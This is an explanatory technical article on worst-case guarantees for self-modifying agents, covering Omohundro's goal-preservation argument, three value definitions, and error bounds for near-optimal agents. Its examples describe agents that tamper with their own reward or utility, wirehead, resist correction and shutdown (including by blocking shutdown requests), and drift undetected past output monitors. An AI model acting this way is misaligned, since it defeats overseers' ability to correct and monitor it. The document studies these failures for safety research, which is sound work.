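# Worst-case analysis of self-modifying agents and whether its results hold for bounded agents

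## Self-modifying agents and worst-case guarantees

A self-modifying agent is a machine that pursues a goal and whose actions can change its own code, its goal, or the rule by which it picks its next action. The change may be deliberate, as when a program patches its own source code, or accidental. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, include indirect ways an agent can modify itself, such as influencing its human operator or exploiting a bug.

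Theorists have proved that designers can make some guarantees about what an agent will become, even if it may make any modification to itself at any time. The proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each modification would do, which is unlikely for a machine in a complex environment. It is harder to establish whether the guarantees still hold for a machine with limited computing power, limited knowledge or slightly faulty judgement. Some need only a small correction, while others weaken over time, however small the fault.

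### Omohundro's argument

The theory grew out of an informal argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the First AGI Conference of 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system will protect its utility function (the rule that scores how desirable outcomes are) against modification. A change to an agent's software affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a faster algorithm benefits it for the rest of its existence, while a new goal makes it pursue something else for just as long. The agent uses its current goal to decide whether to make the change, and the altered future scores poorly by that goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of the conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at an arsonist's suggestion.

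Omohundro allowed for three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function must be stored in physical memory. A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, for instance by rewarding the time that copy is set to zero. It might take up so much storage that deleting an unused part benefits the agent. Or the agent might gain from adding a desire for revenge and showing it to an opponent, since a credible threat deters the opponent.

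Omohundro also expected attempts to forbid self-modification to fail. An agent without access to its own machine code could build a second agent to run the changed program, or add an interpreted layer and make its changes there. Everitt and colleagues take a similar view, which explains why later theorists let the agent make any modification and ask which ones it would choose, rather than assume that barriers hold.

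Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They maintain that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. The formal models do not settle this dispute, because the agent's ranking of its options, including modifications, is an assumption in them and the results are derived from it.

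Omohundro's argument also does not establish how much a loss in the distant future matters today, or what happens when an agent slightly misjudges a modification. Answering these questions requires quantitative analysis.

### The agent and its environment

The standard model divides time into steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment responds with a percept $e_t$, also from a finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

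For example, a robot that looks after one plant might have two actions, *water* and *wait*, and a sensor that returns one of two percepts, *moist* or *dry*. "Always water" is a policy, and so is "water if the last reading was dry, otherwise wait".

Three more ingredients turn the robot into an agent with a goal:

- The belief $\rho$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The robot's belief is that watering leads to a moist reading with probability 0.9 and waiting with probability 0.5, whatever happened before.
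- The utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The robot's utility is 1 when the latest reading is moist and 0 when it is dry.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, multiplies utility once for each step of delay. The robot's is 0.9.

The value of a policy is the discounted utility that the agent expects from following it. Everitt and colleagues write $V$ for the value of a history and $Q$ for the value of a history $h$ plus a next action $a$:

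$$Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(h) = Q^{\pi}(h\,\pi(h)).$$

The expectation is over the next percept $e$. For "always water", the expected utility is 0.9 per step, so $V = 0.9 + 0.9V$ and $V = 9$. For "always wait", it is 0.5 per step, so $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$ and $V = 5$. A robot that waits once and then always waters gets $0.5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.6$.

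No policy can do better than a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. This ceiling is 10 for the robot. A loss of 4 would therefore be serious for the robot but slight for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, whose ceiling is 100. Tětek and colleagues advise comparing every loss with the ceiling.

Value also depends on when it is measured, because $V$ restarts discounting at the history where it is evaluated. Suppose something goes wrong at step 50 and the robot loses 4 in value from that point on. The loss is 4 when measured at step 50, but only $0.9^{49} \times 4$, or about 0.02, when measured from step 1. An agent that plans at step 1 therefore has almost no reason to avoid it, while anyone who relies on the robot at step 50 suffers the full loss.

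### Adding self-modification

The formula for $V$ uses the same policy $\pi$ on both sides, so it implicitly assumes that the agent's next action comes from the policy it has now. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, point to this assumption in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility, but an agent that can rewrite itself has to work out whether they will.

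Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began to build models without the assumption in 2011. In Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the agent's output at each step includes the code it will run next. Everitt and colleagues use a simpler version. Each action is a pair

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; p_{t+1}),$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is an action in the world and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that will choose the next pair. One can think of the names as computer programs and of the policies as what the programs do.

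Suppose the plant robot can select between two policy names. *W* stands for "water, and select *W* again", and *L* stands for "wait, and select *L* again". A robot that starts with (*water*, *W*) has an expected value of 9. A robot that starts with (*water*, *L*) waters once and never again, since *L* always selects itself, so its value is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.4$. Both robots take the same action in the world at step 1, so the difference of 3.6 comes entirely from the name each one selects.

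Everitt and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent chooses its next utility function and then acts optimally under that function. The choice of variant makes little difference in most respects, because a change of goal matters through the change in behaviour it causes.

The model must refer to policies by name because no set of actions can contain every policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories contain earlier actions. If an action could include any policy, there would be at least as many histories as policies, and so at least $2^{|\Pi|}$ policies, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. This is impossible because $2^{|\Pi|}$ is larger than $|\Pi|$, even when $\Pi$ is infinite.

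Not every policy for the plant robot can have a name. Suppose every policy did. For each name *p*, consider the history in which the robot watered, selected *p* and read *moist*. Define a contrary policy that, after that history, waits if the policy named *p* would water and waters if that policy would wait. The contrary policy differs from every named policy after at least one history, so it cannot have a name, which contradicts the assumption. "Any modification" therefore has to mean any modification with a name. This limits the theory little, since Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

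Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, estimate how good each action is in each situation and revise those estimates as rewards come in, so their behaviour in a given situation can change over time. But a policy here is a rule for choosing actions based on the whole history, and the rule "revise the estimates in this way, then act on them" stays the same. A plant robot that tallies which action has more often led to moist soil may wait on day 5 and water on day 50 after identical readings, and still follow a single policy. It modifies itself only if it replaces the tallying rule with another.

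### Modification-independence

A belief or utility function is modification-independent if it gives the same result for any two histories with the same sequence of percepts and actions in the world, even if the names in those histories differ. The robot's utility function is modification-independent because it depends only on the latest reading. A utility function that deducted 0.2 for every change of policy would not be.

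Everitt and colleagues, and later Tětek and colleagues, assume that both belief and utility are modification-independent. The assumption about utility makes the problem harder because it rules out penalties for self-modification. However, a penalty on all self-modification would also discourage good modifications, such as those that may produce the same behaviour in less computing time. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, relies on such improvements. Writing a penalty that spares exactly the good modifications may be difficult, so it is useful to know what an agent does without any penalty.

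The assumption's condition on beliefs excludes environments that react to the agent's code. One example is the Simpleton Gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* traces to Ring and Orseau. The agent can have an extremely high reward if it makes itself permanently unable to do anything but a default action. For example, a gardener might promise to keep the soil moist for ever if the robot installs *L*. The robot's value would rise from 9 to nearly 10, so a perfect optimiser would accept. If the promise is false, the robot is left with a policy that never waters. Orseau and Ring (2012) describe a harsher case in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, every agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment.

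In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved Omohundro's conclusion for environments that cannot read or write the agent's program. After every history, Hibbard's agent picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value, and it keeps its current policy if that ties for best. It would therefore switch only if the new policy were worth strictly more after at least one later percept. This is impossible because the current policy already picks the best available pair after every percept. The proof fails if the current policy picks a pair that is only close to the best, because the new policy may well be worth more.

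Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A physical computer may not meet this condition, since rewriting code takes time and energy, and people who inspect the new code may respond to it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call agents "dualistic" if they are outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A real machine is part of its environment and smaller than it. Tětek and colleagues keep the dualistic setting but acknowledge that self-modification may have no clear definition without it.

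### What a worst-case bound promises

A worst-case bound is a limit on loss that holds for every agent and every environment that meet the stated assumptions. For example, a change of policy cannot reduce an agent's value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, measured from the step at which the new policy takes over, because value always lies between 0 and that figure. For the plant robot the limit is 10, and moving from *W* to *L* reduces its value by 4.

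The figure of 10 describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that their bounds do not imply that every agent of the kind they study will perform so badly. Calculating an average loss would require assigning a probability to each kind of agent and environment, and a low average is compatible with ruin in a rare case. They chose the worst case because it shows whether a formal guarantee is possible at all, which matters most for powerful systems. They grant that the approach may be too pessimistic and recommend probabilistic models as a next step.

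The worst-case analysis still averages over percepts, because value is an expectation over them. A robot that always waters, for example, still gets a dry reading one time in ten. A bound on value holds for every permitted agent and environment, but a single run can do worse than the bound by chance.

A bound is tight if some permitted example reaches it, up to a constant factor. The limit of 10 is tight because if we change the robot's utility function to give 1 whenever the last action was *water* and 0 otherwise, *W* is worth 10 and *L* is worth 0. A limit of 1,000 would also be true, but we could infer nothing about the danger from it, since a better proof could lower it. When a bound is tight, improving the guarantee by more than the constant factor requires a further assumption, such as that human operators can correct the agent's goals along the way, which Tětek and colleagues leave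 out of their model.

This is also why theorists give the agent more freedom than any real machine has. If no modification can cause a loss greater than a certain amount, neither can the few available to a limited agent. But a bound that is tight for the unlimited agent may not be tight for a limited one, because the example that shows it is tight may use a modification the limited agent lacks. For example, a robot without the name *L* cannot select *L*. Tětek and colleagues caution that in a complex environment, an agent with a small ability to modify itself may, over a long time, build it up into a nearly unlimited one.

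### Four meanings of "unbounded"

When theorists call an agent unbounded, they may be referring to its computation, accuracy, capacity or freedom to choose modifications. A guarantee that holds when one of these is limited may fail when another is.

An agent is unbounded in its *choice of modifications* if it can select any named policy at any step. The language-model agents in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) are bounded in this sense. Each consists of a frozen language model, prompts, tools and other code, and can change everything except the model. This limit is independent of computing power, because an agent with infinite computing power but only one policy name cannot modify itself at all.

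AIXI assumes unlimited computation. It takes every computable environment into account, and no computer can run it. Orseau and Ring remark that an actual agent built to this definition would compute for ever and never act. They also show how to limit an agent's computation while leaving it a wide choice of modifications. At each step, their resource-bounded agent picks its next policy within a fixed number of computing steps and a fixed amount of memory, and the policy it picks must respect the same limits. The idea extends Stuart Russell's notion of bounded optimality, in which the optimal agent is the best program that a given machine can run.

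*Accuracy of optimisation* is how close the agent's choices come to the best available. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. For the plant robot, the best value is 9, and waiting once and then watering for ever is worth 8.6. The loss is 0.4, so an ε-optimizer may make this choice if ε = 0.5 but not if ε = 0.3. An agent can be perfectly accurate with very little computation, as with a robot whose whole program is "always water", and vast computation does not help an agent that uses it to run a flawed search.

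*Capacity* is the richness of the set of hypotheses that a learning agent can represent. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity of everything it can turn itself into has a fixed limit. More computation or better optimisation does not in itself break the guarantee. Without that limit, an agent may fit its data perfectly at every step and still fail to learn, because too many hypotheses fit equally well.

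An agent with none of these limits can still start from a false belief or a badly chosen utility function, so wrong knowledge needs separate treatment. The best-known positive result is a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that perfect optimisers modify themselves safely. It assumes that the agent chooses its modifications freely and has perfect accuracy. Tětek and colleagues keep the free choice but allow an error of ε, and the worst possible loss then grows with every step until it reaches its maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

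## Perfectly rational agents free to make any modification

A perfect optimiser always takes the action with the highest value, so how it treats modifications depends on how its designers define value. Everitt and colleagues compare three definitions. Under two of them, an agent can ruin itself even while optimising perfectly, but under the third it never makes a harmful modification.

### Three definitions of value

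When an agent can change itself, its designers must make two further choices in defining value. They must decide whether to score future outcomes with the agent's current utility function or the one it will have by then, and whether to predict its future actions from its current policy or the policy it selects.

Let $u$ and $\pi$ be the current utility function and policy, and let $u'$ and $\pi'$ be the ones that action $a$ selects for the next step. The three definitions are:

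$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u'(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(hae)\right] \\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}(hae)\right] \\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\text{re}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi'}(hae)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic formula scores each step with the utility function the agent has just selected. The other two use the same $u$ throughout the calculation.

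| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts the future from | Attitude to modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future utility function | either policy | seeks it | lives only to survive |
| Ignorant | current utility function | current policy | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | current utility function | selected policy | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

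Everitt and colleagues judge all three agents by their performance, defined as the expected discounted utility under the agent's *initial* utility function, given the modifications the agent will actually make. This measure assumes that the initial utility function captures what the designers want.

### Hedonistic agents

The hedonistic definition differs from the ignorant one only if the agent can change its utility function. Suppose it can and selects the constant function $u' = 1$ at every step, along with any action in the world. The function selected at a step is already used to evaluate that step's outcome, so the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step and reaches the maximum total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The modification is therefore optimal, as the paper's Theorem 14 states.

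For the plant robot, honest watering is worth 9 and adopting the constant utility function is worth 10. A hedonistic robot therefore adopts the constant function, after which it has no reason to water. If it then always waits, it values its future at 10, but its performance is 5. Everitt and colleagues note that a version of the theorem holds even if a hedonistic agent correctly predicts its future actions.

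The main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won, and the agent's initial utility is this reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts the command `setAgentUtility("return 1")`, which replaces the utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent sends the command. Its utility is then 1 whatever happens on the board, and the only remaining risk to this is that someone might change the function back.

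In the worst case, the modified agent cares only about its own survival and is hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues regard computer viruses as very simple agents of this kind. In a milder case, the modified agent does not care whether anyone shuts it down. The theorem does not determine which of these will happen.

A standard reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises the reward it will observe, has a similar incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. The agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. The settings become correct if the agent passes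 the tile where the user stands. An optimal standard agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

### Ignorant agents

An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts that it will keep following its current policy whichever policy it selects. The plant robot, following *W* ("water, and select *W* again"), would value the action (*water*, *L*) at $0.9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9$, the same as (*water*, *W*), even though the robot would never water under *L* and the true value of (*water*, *L*) is 5.4.

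Theorem 15 generalises the example. If two policies differ only in the successor they select after one particular history, their ignorant values are equal. The choice of successor could affect value only through the probabilities of percepts, the utility of outcomes or the predicted later actions. Belief and utility are modification-independent, so the choice does not affect the percept probabilities or the utility. The predicted actions are also unaffected, because they come from the current policy, which the theorem assumes does not depend on past modifications.

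An ignorant chess agent expects to keep playing good chess whether or not it makes the change to its utility function. It therefore rates a move the same with the change as without it. If it happens to choose the change, it makes its later moves with no preference for winning over losing.

In the model, an agent can modify itself while acting, with no penalty, so the ignorant agent values modifying itself and staying unchanged exactly equally. A real machine may do worse, because a useful physical action can also damage it. An ignorant Mars rover might drive over rocks to save a minute, because it calculates as if its computer will keep working as before. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. An accurate model of the machine's own hardware does not fix this fault if the value function doesn't use the model.

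### Realistic agents

A realistic agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts its actions from the policy it selects. It correctly values (*water*, *L*) at 5.4 and rejects it. The chess agent likewise foresees that, with a constant utility function, it would play carelessly and win fewer games. Those losses lower the score under its current utility function, so it does not send the command.

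Theorem 16 extends this to every later step. Suppose the agent's first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by the realistic definition after every history, and its belief and initial utility function are modification-independent. Then, for every step $t$ and every sequence of percepts, the policy in force at that step, $\pi_t$, picks an action exactly as good as the one $\pi_1$ would pick:

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

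Here $h$ is the history that the agent's own choices produce, and the subscript 1 on $Q$ means that $Q$ is calculated using the initial utility function.

The proof first shows that past modifications do not change the best value available. For any self-modifying policy, the actions it leads to in the world define an ordinary policy with the same value in a world without self-modification. Self-modification therefore cannot raise the best value above that of the best ordinary policy. The agent can always reach this value by selecting a policy that acts like the best ordinary one and then keeps selecting itself, as *W* does. The best value available after a history therefore depends only on the percepts and the actions in the world.

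The rest is an induction. Suppose $\pi_t$ picks a best action $(\check{a}, \pi_{t+1})$ after history $h$. Compare it with $(\check{a}, \pi_1)$, which has the same action in the world but brings back the first policy. Both lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities, and to the same utility at this step. After each percept, $\pi_1$ achieves the best available value. If $\pi_{t+1}$ achieved less after even one percept, then

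$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h(\check{a}, \pi_{t+1})) < Q_1^{\text{re}}(h(\check{a}, \pi_1)),$$

because the belief gives every percept a probability above zero. But then $\pi_t$ would not have picked a best action, which contradicts the supposition. So $\pi_{t+1}$ picks a best action after every percept. Since $\pi_1$ is optimal at step 1, the policy at step 2 is optimal too, and so on without end.

The strict inequality rules out even very small faults. Suppose the plant robot can also select a policy *D*, which waits once if the latest reading was dry, waters if it was moist, and selects *W* in either case. After a dry reading, *D* is worth 8.6 instead of 9, and a dry reading has probability 0.1 after watering. Selecting *D* therefore lowers the expected value by $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.036$. A perfect optimiser would not select *D*, but an agent whose choices may fall short of the optimum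 by 0.04 could.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well, because its value function measures the same thing as their standard of performance. The theorem also shows that the agent's choices never get worse. This holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1, because discounting makes a distant loss small but never zero, and a perfect optimiser avoids any loss, however small.

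It also leaves the agent free to make harmless modifications. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) makes a similar distinction for an agent that builds petrol or electric cars. The agent avoids creating successors with "materially different" reward functions, meaning those that would lead a successor to take actions that no longer maximise the original function. Before someone presses a particular button, the agent builds petrol cars. Changing its reward for electric cars doesn't affect that decision, provided the new reward stays below the one for petrol cars.

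Designers who want the guarantee have to build the agent to evaluate the future with its current utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent does this, so it does not resolve the objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.

### Comparison with Hibbard's proof

Hibbard's earlier proof, Proposition 4, relies on the rule that the agent keeps its current policy in a tie. Hibbard defends this rule by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. The proposition therefore shows that a perfect optimiser *can* leave itself unmodified, but it does not rule out that another perfect optimiser could break ties differently and select a harmful policy.

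Theorem 16 does exclude it, since it covers every optimal policy however the agent breaks ties. This result is more useful for safety because designers want to know that nothing can go wrong, and the existence of one safe policy does not tell them that. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents. In the model, an ignorant agent with the same tie-breaking rule would never modify itself, but only because of that rule, and a slight gain in utility from a self-damaging action would override it.

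### Whether the equality can fail

Tětek and colleagues derive a version of Theorem 16 by setting ε to 0 in their own analysis of ε-optimizers. They obtain the equality only "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They say that this limitation is fundamental and that a counterexample to the original statement is easy to find, but they do not give one.

A counterexample is possible if some percept has probability zero. Suppose the plant robot believed that watering always leads to a moist reading. Watering for ever would then be worth 10, but so would watering after a moist reading and waiting for ever after a dry one. A perfect optimiser could therefore select the second policy. If a dry reading did occur, that policy would be worth 5 and watering for ever would be worth 10. The equality would fail, but only after a history that the robot considered impossible.

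Both papers exclude this case by assuming a finite set of percepts and a belief with *full support*, which gives each percept a positive probability after every history and action. Because the policies are deterministic, the probability of a finite percept sequence is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too. If the equality failed for even one sequence, it would fail with positive probability. "Almost surely" and "for every percept sequence" are therefore equivalent here, and Theorem 16 is correct as Everitt and colleagues stated it. The weaker "almost surely" is necessary only if the belief rules out some percepts or the sensor has a continuous range of readings.

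Another difference between the papers is that Everitt and colleagues require the first policy to be optimal after every history, whereas the main theorem of Tětek and colleagues on ε-optimizers requires near-optimality only at the start. Even exact optimality at the start does not guarantee the equality. For example, a first policy could water and select *W* at step 1, but be set to wait and select *L* at any later step. It is optimal at the start, with a value of 9, because *W* takes over before the bad instructions apply. At step 2, *W* is worth 9 and the first policy would be worth 5, so the equality fails after every percept. This failure is harmless because the later policy is the better one.

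### Conditions of the guarantee

Theorem 16 covers only the histories that the agent's own choices produce. If the plant robot waters at step 1, the policy it selects may contain any instructions for histories in which it waited. These instructions never take effect as long as only the agent can change its policy. Everitt and colleagues do not model changes made by anyone else, although Orseau and Ring had included such changes in their model of an agent inside its environment.

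The agent must also know what each modification does. A chess agent that mistook `setAgentUtility` for a harmless display command could send it despite having a realistic value function. Everitt and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption next, by letting the agent learn what its modifications do.

An agent that preserves its utility function may still falsify the function's inputs. The chess agent's utility is its reward, and the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to give a reward of 1 for lost games. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and treat it as a separate problem because the agent changes its percepts without modifying itself.

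The 2019 paper divides modification-independence into three assumptions, each of which can fail in its own way:

- The reward function is *private*, so it cannot directly affect the world. If others can see it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is *uninformative* about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent may change it in order to learn something from the user's reaction.
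- It is *state-based*, so it rewards states of the world and places no value on the reward function itself.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that if all three hold, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. Privacy may be hard to ensure among several advanced agents. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops Omohundro's example of an agent that changes its goal and reveals the change to an opponent, and argues that such strategic pressures could lead many kinds of agent to adopt similar components in their utility functions.

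### Resistance to correction

The theorem protects the initial utility function even if that function is wrong. Suppose the plant robot's designers mistakenly give it a utility of 1 for a dry reading. Always waiting is then worth 5 to the robot, and always watering is worth 1. If the designers correct the mistake, the robot will water and lose 4 by its current utility function. A realistic robot would give up almost 4 to prevent the correction.

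In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, a realistic agent keeps the faulty settings, walks around the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to avoid the user or alter the settings itself, so it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

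A realistic agent may also drop features that its designers added on purpose, such as exploration, in which it sometimes tries an apparently inferior action to learn about its environment. If the plant robot waited at random on one step in ten, its expected utility per step would fall from 0.9 to 0.86 and its value from 9 to 8.6. Because it believes that switching to *W* would gain 0.4, it would stop exploring, even if its belief about watering was wrong and exploration would have revealed the error.

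Value learning, in which the agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, has the same weakness. The agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, by which further learning is a loss, so it may modify itself to stop learning. Designers can avoid this by giving the agent a fixed but unknown goal, the reward function that the user intends, and having it treat the user's actions as evidence about that goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's update is trustworthy. The approach depends on correct assumptions about how the user's behaviour relates to the intended goal. With the wrong assumptions, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

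*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead constructs a new goal that leads the agent to accept corrections. In its example, an agent must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. By default, the agent goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press a button that blocks requests. If they reward it for accepting, it deliberately triggers requests.

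Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to block them another way. The designers calculate how much each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused. The agent receives that amount immediately, whether or not it refuses, and a small bonus if it accepts. Its discount factor is 0, so it ignores what happens after the current step. The agent's best choice is therefore to go straight to the target and accept any requested update.

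Hudson proves that the construction works for every goal that places no value on the agent's goal itself. Until an update request arrives, the agent pursues the original goal as well as it would without the construction. This result does not contradict Theorem 16, which assumes a discount factor above 0. With a factor of 0, the future policy drops out of the agent's own value, and the strict inequality in the induction becomes an equality. Changes to the goal outside the official channel still count against an action, because the action's value includes the harm they would do. The proof requires the optimal policy for the original goal. It also requires that blocking updates by other means leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise the agent would have no reason not to press the button.

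## Agents that optimise almost perfectly

A perfect optimiser turns down every modification that has a cost, but an ε-optimizer may accept one that costs it up to ε. A cost that looks tiny when the agent makes the choice can be very large by the time it arrives. Tětek and colleagues calculated how large. By their Theorem 7, a self-modifying agent that starts out as an ε-optimizer may, by step $t$, have lost as much as

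$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of its expected future value. The first term grows exponentially with $t$. The second is the ceiling on value, so an agent that reaches it has nothing left to lose.

### Deriving the bound

An agent with policy $\pi$ is an ε-optimizer at a history $h$ if

$$Q(h\,\pi(h)) \ge \sup_{\pi'} Q(h\,\pi'(h)) - \varepsilon,$$

where the supremum is the best value that any policy can reach from $h$. $Q$ is the realistic value, so every later mistake by a successor counts against the agent's first choice, but it counts at a discount.

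Let δ be the agent's expected loss at step $t$. This is the gap between the best value available at step $t$ and the value the agent will actually get from there, averaged over the percepts that may have come before. Now imagine a second agent that behaves exactly like the first up to step $t-1$ and follows the best policy from then on. The two agents collect the same utility in the first $t-1$ steps. After that the second collects δ more, which is worth $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. But the first agent is an ε-optimizer at step 1, so no other agent can beat it by more than ε there. Hence

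$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The loss also cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proof needs modification-independence to ensure that the second agent can still reach the best value at step $t$, whatever modifications it has copied from the first. If ε is 0, the bound is 0 at every step, which is the safety result for perfect optimisers.

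For ε = 0.01, the bound first reaches the following sizes at these steps:

| Possible expected loss | γ = 0.9 (ceiling 10) | γ = 0.99 (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | step 23 | step 231 |
| 1 | step 45 | step 460 |
| 10 | step 67 | step 689 |
| 100 | impossible | step 918 |

Sixty-seven steps take about two months for a robot that acts once a day and about a minute for one that acts once a second.

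Heavier discounting speeds up the decline because late losses then reduce the value at the start by less. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives step 45 about 1% of the weight of step 1, so a loss of 1 at step 45 reduces its value at the start by only 0.01, which is within the permitted error of ε = 0.01. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the same loss would reduce that value by 0.64, far more than the permitted error. The comparison hardly changes if both agents may err by the same share of their ceiling. An agent with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 could lose everything by step 689, about ten times as late as step 67 for the agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

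Greater accuracy delays the decline only slightly. With γ = 0.9, halving ε delays it by fewer than seven steps. To guarantee an expected loss below 1, a tenth of the ceiling, at step 1,000, a designer would need an ε of about $2 \times 10^{-46}$. With γ = 0.99, an ε of about 0.0004 would keep the loss at step 1,000 below a tenth of the ceiling for that γ.

### A chain of policies that reaches the bound

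Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing an agent that declines almost as fast as the theorem permits. Their example can be applied to the version of the plant robot that gets a utility of 1 for watering and 0 for waiting. The robot has an endless list of policies, *W1*, *W2*, *W3* and so on, each of which selects the next one on the list. The first 66 also water the plant, and all the policies from *W67* onwards wait.

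With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts with *W1* waters for 66 steps and then never again. At step 67, watering for ever would be worth 10, but the robot will get 0. Discounted to step 1, this loss is $0.9^{66} \times 10$, or just under 0.0096, so the robot is an ε-optimizer at the start for ε = 0.01. Its loss is 0.097 at step 23, where the bound is 0.102, and 0.98 at step 45, where the bound is 1.03. For other values of ε and γ, a similar chain comes within a factor of γ of the bound.

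The robot's behaviour gives no warning. At step 45 it has watered the plant every time, and its loss comes entirely from what its successors will do. *SAHOO (2026)*, a proposed set of safeguards for models that improve themselves over many cycles, measures drift from the first model rather than the previous one, so that noisy changes between cycles do not mask a long-term trend. This is sensible when the drift shows in a model's outputs, but the first 66 policies in the chain all water in the same way, so comparing their actions would reveal no drift until the plant was already going without water.

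### Rare disasters

The bound limits the expected loss, and a particular run can be far worse. Suppose that the first percept is α with probability $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ and β otherwise. The action at step 2 then fixes the agent's utility for ever: 1 per step if it takes action *a*, and 0 if it takes action *b*. An agent might select a policy that takes *a* after β and *b* after α. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, α has a probability of 0.001, so the expected loss at step 1 is $0.001 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 0.009$, which the definition permits. Yet if α does occur, the agent loses the full 10 at step 2, where the bound on the expected loss is only 0.011. (In print, Tětek and colleagues attach the wrong action to β, the common percept, which would cost the agent almost everything on average. The example works with the two percepts exchanged.)

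The theorem still limits how *likely* such a disaster is. A loss measured against the best available value is never negative, so the probability of having lost everything is at most the bound divided by the ceiling. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.1% at step 2 and 10% at step 45, and from step 67 the theorem gives no limit.

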